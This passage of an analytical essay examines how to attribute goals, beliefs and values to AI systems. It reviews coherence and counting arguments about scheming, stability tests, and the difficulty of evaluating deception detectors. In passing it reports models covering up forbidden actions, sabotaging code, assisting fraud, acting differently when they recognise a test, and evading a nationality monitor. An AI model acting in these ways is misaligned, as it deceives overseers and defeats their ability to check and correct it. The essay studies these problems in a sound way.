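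Seven months later, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, gives a less hopeful general picture in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had already published case studies, in July 2026, of models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

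Lindsey's judgement is compatible with the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why*, which include both failures and successes. Carry-over seems to depend on both the training and the problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten known problems, such as flattering users. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models. But researchers already knew how to measure these problems, and a successfully instilled value should also affect behaviour in situations that nobody thought to measure.

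### What stability can show

Stability across contexts is part of having a goal, but it isn't enough for valuing, since a thermostat and a filter that blocks a rude word in every conversation are both stable in this way. Stability also doesn't show that a system can feel or has something at stake, and on some views nothing matters to a system without one of these.

Perfect stability is also too much to ask. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed decades ago that people choose differently between the same options when the descriptions change, and we still say that people have values. The kind of change matters more than the amount. A model that values honesty should give the same answer when a survey lists its options in reverse order, but it may reasonably treat lying about a surprise party differently from falsifying an invoice. If its answers depend on the order of the options but not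 on the facts of the case, "it values honesty" is a poor description.

The contexts in which a preference persists also help show whether it belongs to the network, the character or the conversation. A preference that survives changes of format, task and character is a good candidate for a value of the network. One that appears only when the AI is called Claude belongs to the character, and one that disappears when the conversation ends belongs to the conversation. On present evidence, chat models have some preferences of each kind, and we can't tell which are which from a coherent set of survey answers.

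Another difficulty with tests of stability is that the test is itself a context. A model may recognise an artificial scenario and behave as the evaluator seems to want. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about the tests they were taking. Surprisingly, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models even though they did not accurately predict how often each would misbehave.

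## What the cases share and what alignment analysis can take from them

The four questions that separated the two hospital robots also separate the other systems:

| System | What does it represent? | What does it pursue? | What does the observer supply? | What does the attribution let anyone predict or change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Nothing | Nothing | Everything | Only that it will lie still |
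| Letter-counting loop | Matching bytes, at most | Nothing beyond the end of the file | Whether the bytes are a's or slashes | The count, for a known encoding |
| Magnetic bacterium | North, down or low oxygen | Water low in oxygen | Which link in the causal chain is the content | Where it will swim, even near a magnet |
| Thermostat | Too cold or too warm | A temperature band | Any claim that warmth matters to it | Its response to an open window; the dial changes the goal |
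| Glider search | A grid and Life's rule | 100 gliders at a chosen step | What "glider" means in a new model | What it will look for if the number changes |
| Stored glider answer | Nothing about Life | Nothing it could pursue another way | The story that it chose | The result, with no goal to edit |
| Othello network | The colours of most discs | Likely next moves | Labels such as "mine" or "black" | Which moves follow from an edited board |
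| Maze network | Roughly where the cheese is | Cheese or the top right corner | Whether an edit changes a goal or a belief | Where the mouse goes after an edit, much of the time |
| Chat model | Much about the world, unevenly | Varies with the character and the task | The format of the question and the bearer of the values | Answers to similar questions; conduct less reliably |

These systems differ in more than one way, so they can't be ranked on a single scale from mindless to minded. The glider search and the Othello network both have an inner model that later steps use, but only the glider search compares options against a goal. The Othello network's training on random games didn't favour winning moves. The magnetic bacterium doesn't compare options, yet natural selection supplies a standard by which its steering can go wrong. The glider search does far more computation than the bacterium,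 but 100 is the right number only because its programmer chose it.

The attributions also differ in how well they hold up under intervention. "It keeps the room near 20°C" stays true if someone opens a window, but not if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. "It wants cheese" fails for the maze network in more than a quarter of the mazes where the mouse must choose between the cheese and the corner. When the Othello network's internal representation of the board is edited, the network nearly always predicts moves that are legal on the edited board.

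An engineer can learn all this without deciding which of the systems have minds, but Worley's case against relying on interpreted ontology and values starts from that decision.

### Working on a picture of the system

Worley objected in the 2018 thread that interpreting a mindless system "separates us from the systems' own capacities". An engineer who reasons about what a program wants may spend months trying to correct a want that exists only in the engineer's description of the program.

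*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a robot whose program finds anything that looks blue and shoots it with a laser. If someone projects a blue hologram, the robot will keep shooting at the hologram. A bystander who thinks the robot wants to rid the world of blue would wrongly expect it to destroy the projector. In the essay, the robot's makers wanted to attack terrorists in blue uniforms. That goal explains why they wrote the program, but the program doesn't contain it.

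A test exposes the mistake, as it does with the nurse and the cheap hospital robot. But the better description, "it shoots whatever looks blue", is still somebody's picture of the robot, and a faulty camera could make it wrong. Engineers can't work on a system without some picture of it, so Worley's objection is a reason to prefer attributions that identify a part of the system someone can change, not a reason to do without attributions.

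### The argument for assuming a mind

Worley's other argument concerns which mistakes researchers can afford. A *false positive* is a belief that an alignment scheme will work when it won't, and a *false negative* is the rejection of a scheme that would have worked. Combining the 2018 draft with Worley's 2019 revision gives this argument:

1. AGI will probably lead either to great success or to catastrophe, so false positives are much worse than false negatives.
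2. Schemes that work only on an AGI's algorithm or behaviour don't depend on whether it has a mind.
3. Schemes that engage with its understanding and values will probably fail if it has no mind.
4. Other things being equal, researchers should therefore assume that it has no mind.
5. Other things are not equal, because schemes limited to algorithms and behaviour will probably fail anyway.
6. Researchers should therefore assume a mind and accept the extra risk.

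Worley's draft and revision gave different reasons for expecting schemes limited to algorithms and behaviour to fail. The draft compared algorithmic schemes with early symbolic AI, whose programmers tried to write intelligence by hand and found it too complex. The revision dropped this comparison and relied on *Goodhart's curse*, which the draft had used only against behavioural schemes.

Goodhart's curse combines two problems. The first is that a measure becomes less reliable when people aim at it. Officials in colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. The second is that the option that looks best is usually worse than it looks. Suppose ten AI designs are equally well aligned, and a test scores each with a random error whose standard deviation is one point. On average, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high,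 or about 3.2 points with a thousand designs. Worley concluded that developers who keep choosing changes that seem to improve alignment will select for the appearance of alignment.

But a disappointing choice can still be a good one. If the designs' true quality varies as much as the test's errors, the highest-scoring of ten designs will on average score about 2.2 points above the mean and really be about 1.1 points above it, which is still much better than a design picked at random. An advantage of 1.1 points may not be enough to avoid catastrophe, as Worley could reply, but then the argument depends on how good a design has to be, which we can't work out from Goodhart's curse.

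Trazzi reconstructed the draft's argument step by step in the thread and found an unstated premise that schemes that engage with a mind are more likely to produce an aligned AGI than schemes that don't. Worley agreed. In reply to cousin_it, Worley explained that schemes that engage with a mind started with the same probability of success as any other class of techniques, and that the evidence had lowered the probability only for schemes that don't.

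Equal starting chances don't show that schemes that engage with a mind are more likely to succeed. Suppose both kinds of scheme start with a 10% chance of success, and Goodhart's curse reduces the chance for mindless schemes to 2%. If there is a 10% chance that the AGI will have a mind, and schemes that engage with a mind always fail without one, their overall chance of success is 1%. Goodhart's curse should lower that estimate too, because developers would still have to judge whether the AGI's values matched their own, and would keep whatever seemed to work.

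Another commenter thought that the comparison with symbolic AI cancelled out, because an AGI built from explicit rules should also be easier to align. The commenter saw the main risk as wasted effort on methods that don't suit the AI people eventually build. Worley replied that wasted effort is better than pursuing something more likely to kill everyone. But by Worley's own account, assuming a mind carries the greater risk of false positives.

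The draft went further and concluded that alignment would *require* an AGI with a mind. A developer who accepted this would need to know how to build such an AGI and check that it had a mind, but Worley gave no method for either. The third premise is also doubtful, because one could apply de Blanc's translation procedure to the glider search.

### Prediction and control

The opposing case is that alignment researchers need to predict and control what a system does, and that mathematics can let them do both whether or not the system has a mind. The other paper Worley cited, *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015), supports this. It considers agents that maximise expected utility and have to learn new values while they operate. Such an agent's current values affect how it learns, and most values give it a reason to avoid changing them.

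Suppose the calculating hospital robot gets 1 unit of utility per delivery and expects to make ten deliveries today. It could ask a nurse whether it should clean floors instead. There is a 50% chance that the nurse will say yes, in which case the robot would adopt new values and make only two deliveries. By its current values, asking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 and not asking is worth 10, so we can predict that it won't ask. If an engineer adds a single bonus of 5 for asking, asking is worth 11, and the engineer can expect the robot to ask.

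This prediction doesn't need mental terms, which supports cousin_it, but it does assume that the robot actually chooses by this calculation. The engineer who built the robot knows that it does. Nobody writes a utility function into a trained network, so a researcher who describes such a network as a utility maximiser has to show that the description fits. Two disputes about advanced AI depend on what such a description implies.

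### Whether coherence implies a goal

Suppose an agent will pay a penny to swap its kayak for a parrot, another to swap the parrot for a horse, and a third to swap the horse for the kayak. It ends up with the same kayak and three fewer pennies. *Coherence arguments* use cases like this to show that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can give something up and get nothing in return. Some people infer that a very intelligent AI would avoid any such losses that humans could notice, and that we should therefore expect it to behave like an expected utility maximiser and pursue its goal in dangerous ways.

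Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that every policy maximises the expected value of some utility function. As with the mouse that counted as a perfect maximiser, the function can assign 1 to whatever the policy would do at each step and 0 to anything else. If some actions can end the process early, the function should also assign 0 to every step after the first departure from the policy. Otherwise, the agent might depart once to prolong the process and gain more utility. A robot that only twitches in a fixed sequence perfectly maximises this function, but nobody would expect it to seize resources.

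Shah argues only that intelligence and coherence don't imply a goal. People might still build AI systems with goals because such systems are useful, and Shah treats that as a separate argument.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence pushes systems towards having goals but doesn't guarantee them. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One plausible connection is training. A robot that rides the lift up and down all morning maximises a utility function that rewards riding the lift. But training it on how many medicines it delivers will weaken that habit and strengthen whatever gets medicines to the wards.

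That is a good reason to expect goal-directed systems, but it depends on training rewarding outcomes, which the mathematics of coherence doesn't establish. "It maximises expected utility" becomes a prediction only when we specify what the utility can depend on. If the utility depends only on deliveries, we can predict that a capable robot will look for another route when the lift breaks down, but if it can depend on every detail of the robot's history, we can't predict anything.

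### Counting possible goals

In a report on *scheming*, Joe Carlsmith considered whether an AI might behave well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. One argument in the report is that many different goals could give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas an AI that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to do as well in training. By this argument, more of the possible goals lead to scheming, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

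*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. Its training data contained 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to answer the remaining problems has about 430 million digits, and almost all of them give mostly wrong answers. Counting these ways would lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, but such networks learn to add.

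Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. The weights of these networks were often close to those that ordinary training finds. So ordinary training avoids bad solutions that are nearby, and we can't treat it as a random draw.

Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. A follow-up essay from May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, explains the problem with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, then draw a random line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is

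- 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random on the circle;
- 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line at right angles through it;
- 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

Each method treats its own possibilities as equally likely. Counting goals has the same problem, because someone first has to decide how to describe the possible goals and which differences make two goals distinct.

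A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay replied that a proper count of networks already favours simple rules. Suppose ten bits specify a network. If a rule needs only three of them, the other seven can take any values, so 128 networks follow that rule. Only one network follows a rule that needs all ten. This count can explain why networks learn to add, which weakens the comparison with addition. But it doesn't show that training will produce the goal its designers intended, since a simpler goal may fit the training equally well.

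Another comment describes a program trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to go right instead of going for the coin. When its trainers moved the coin in a few per cent of games, it learned to go for the coin. Countless strange goals would also have fitted those games, so this is evidence that a small change in training can favour the intended goal.

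However, that program couldn't have schemed. A system that understood its training might fetch the coin to avoid correction, whatever its goal was, so moving the coin would reveal nothing about that goal. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That seems too confident, because much of their evidence comes from networks that couldn't scheme.

In the comments, the 2026 essay's author allows that counts provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train systems. Very few of the possible animals at least as intelligent as a mouse have legs, but evolution has often produced legs because they are useful. We don't yet know how hard it is to make training favour systems that are safe for people.

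Belrose and Pope also question whether there are any goals to count. They contrast *goal realism*, which treats a goal as a basic cause of behaviour, with *goal reductionism*, which treats it as a way of describing behaviour. In their example, a hospital's planning system generates many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier considers least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the system searched through more plans, it would probably find ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate, rather than start blackmailing people to prevent lawsuits.

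The example shows that a part labelled "objective" needn't describe what the whole system does. Animals may not store their goals in a separate place either. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brains tracked their progress through a task, and suggest that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. But the calculating hospital robot has a number that an engineer can change to redirect it. Whether a system has a separable goal depends on the system, and can't be inferred from realism or reductionism alone.

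Belrose and Pope add that a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet is, for all practical purposes, aimed at the right things. That is reasonable if we know which situations it will meet, but the two medical AIs behaved identically until their patients started taking a second drug.

### What a deception detector has to assume

A tool that could detect when an AI was trying to deceive its developers would make scheming less dangerous. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why such a tool is hard to test in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They define *strategic deception* as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. To test a detector, researchers need examples they know are deceptive or honest, so they need to know what the AI believes and wants.

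A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have misled its owner about needing to go out. It might have intended to, or it might only have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether it changes its behaviour when the owner is clearly sceptical. Smith and colleagues describe a similar problem with a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded decisions against applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe those applicants more critically. This could be a plan to fool the monitor or a habit that training reinforced.

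Role-play causes a different difficulty. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty test, a model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks about a breach that the agent has reason to hide. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but also described the agent's posture and facial expression, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If the model was writing fiction, it may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

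In another test, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. They found it very hard to make Gemini give up this identity, whereas telling it to stop role-playing almost always ended its part in the MASK scenarios. They think the prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest, even though it normally identifies itself correctly.

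Smith and colleagues relate all three difficulties to a triad of beliefs, desires and actions, in which knowing two often lets us infer the third. A biologist can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety and then infer its beliefs from what it does. We are often unsure about both the beliefs and the desires of a language model. In a conversation, its only actions are the things it writes, so we can't check what it writes against anything else it does. This is a practical version of the problem with the mouse, whose behaviour fitted different combinations of rewards and planners.

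When a current model writes down a plan to mislead someone, researchers can label the case as deception with fair confidence. But a detector tested only on such cases may recognise only the written plan, and would then miss a model that deceived people without writing one. Training a model to hold a known belief doesn't avoid the labelling problem, since researchers still have to check whether the model has acquired the belief.

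Smith and colleagues accept Dennett's undemanding view of belief, but find that even on this view researchers often lack the evidence to choose the right attribution. They don't conclude that deception is impossible to detect. They favour changing the circumstances to test competing explanations, and studying AI agents that can act as well as talk.

The choice can determine what a developer should do. For example, OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had no satisfying explanation for some of its agents' misbehaviour. Clearer instructions may be enough for an agent that misunderstood what it could do. But if the agent was trying to escape oversight, they might only teach it what to hide. The developer would then need to restrict the agent's access and look for evidence the agent couldn't control.

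### When an attribution can support a safety decision

We should base a safety decision on an attribution only if some possible behaviour would count against the attribution, and its supporters should say which behaviour before they run the test. This rules out "It wants to do whatever it does", which fits any behaviour. "It wants to deliver the medicines" meets the condition if the robot has another route when the lift breaks down, because failing to take that route would count against it.

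The attribution also has to predict the model's behaviour better than any rival that would lead to a different decision. A developer who finds a false statement in a model's report, for example, needs to know whether the model was mistaken, playing a part or trying to mislead someone. Varying the model's information, its role and the consequences of its answer can help separate these explanations. If researchers can also edit the internal state they think represents the belief, the edit should change the model's behaviour the way the attribution predicts.

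Tests should resemble the situations in which people will rely on the result. A hundred successful deliveries on ordinary days are weak evidence of what a robot will do during a fire. Rajcic and Søgaard, who propose studying AI agents in simulations, use the philosopher Emily Sullivan's term *link uncertainty* for doubt about how well a model or simulation matches the real world. If a system might recognise that it is being tested, some of the evidence has to come from real use or from internal states. Anyone who attributes an ontology or values to a system should also specify whether they mean the network, a character or a single conversation, because the results of testing one may not hold for the others.

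The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision. Worley's distinction between false positives and false negatives helps set the standard, even if we reject the argument for assuming a mind. A few suspicious test results may justify delaying a model's release, because a false alarm usually causes only a delay. A developer would need much better evidence that a model shares people's values before letting it work without supervision.
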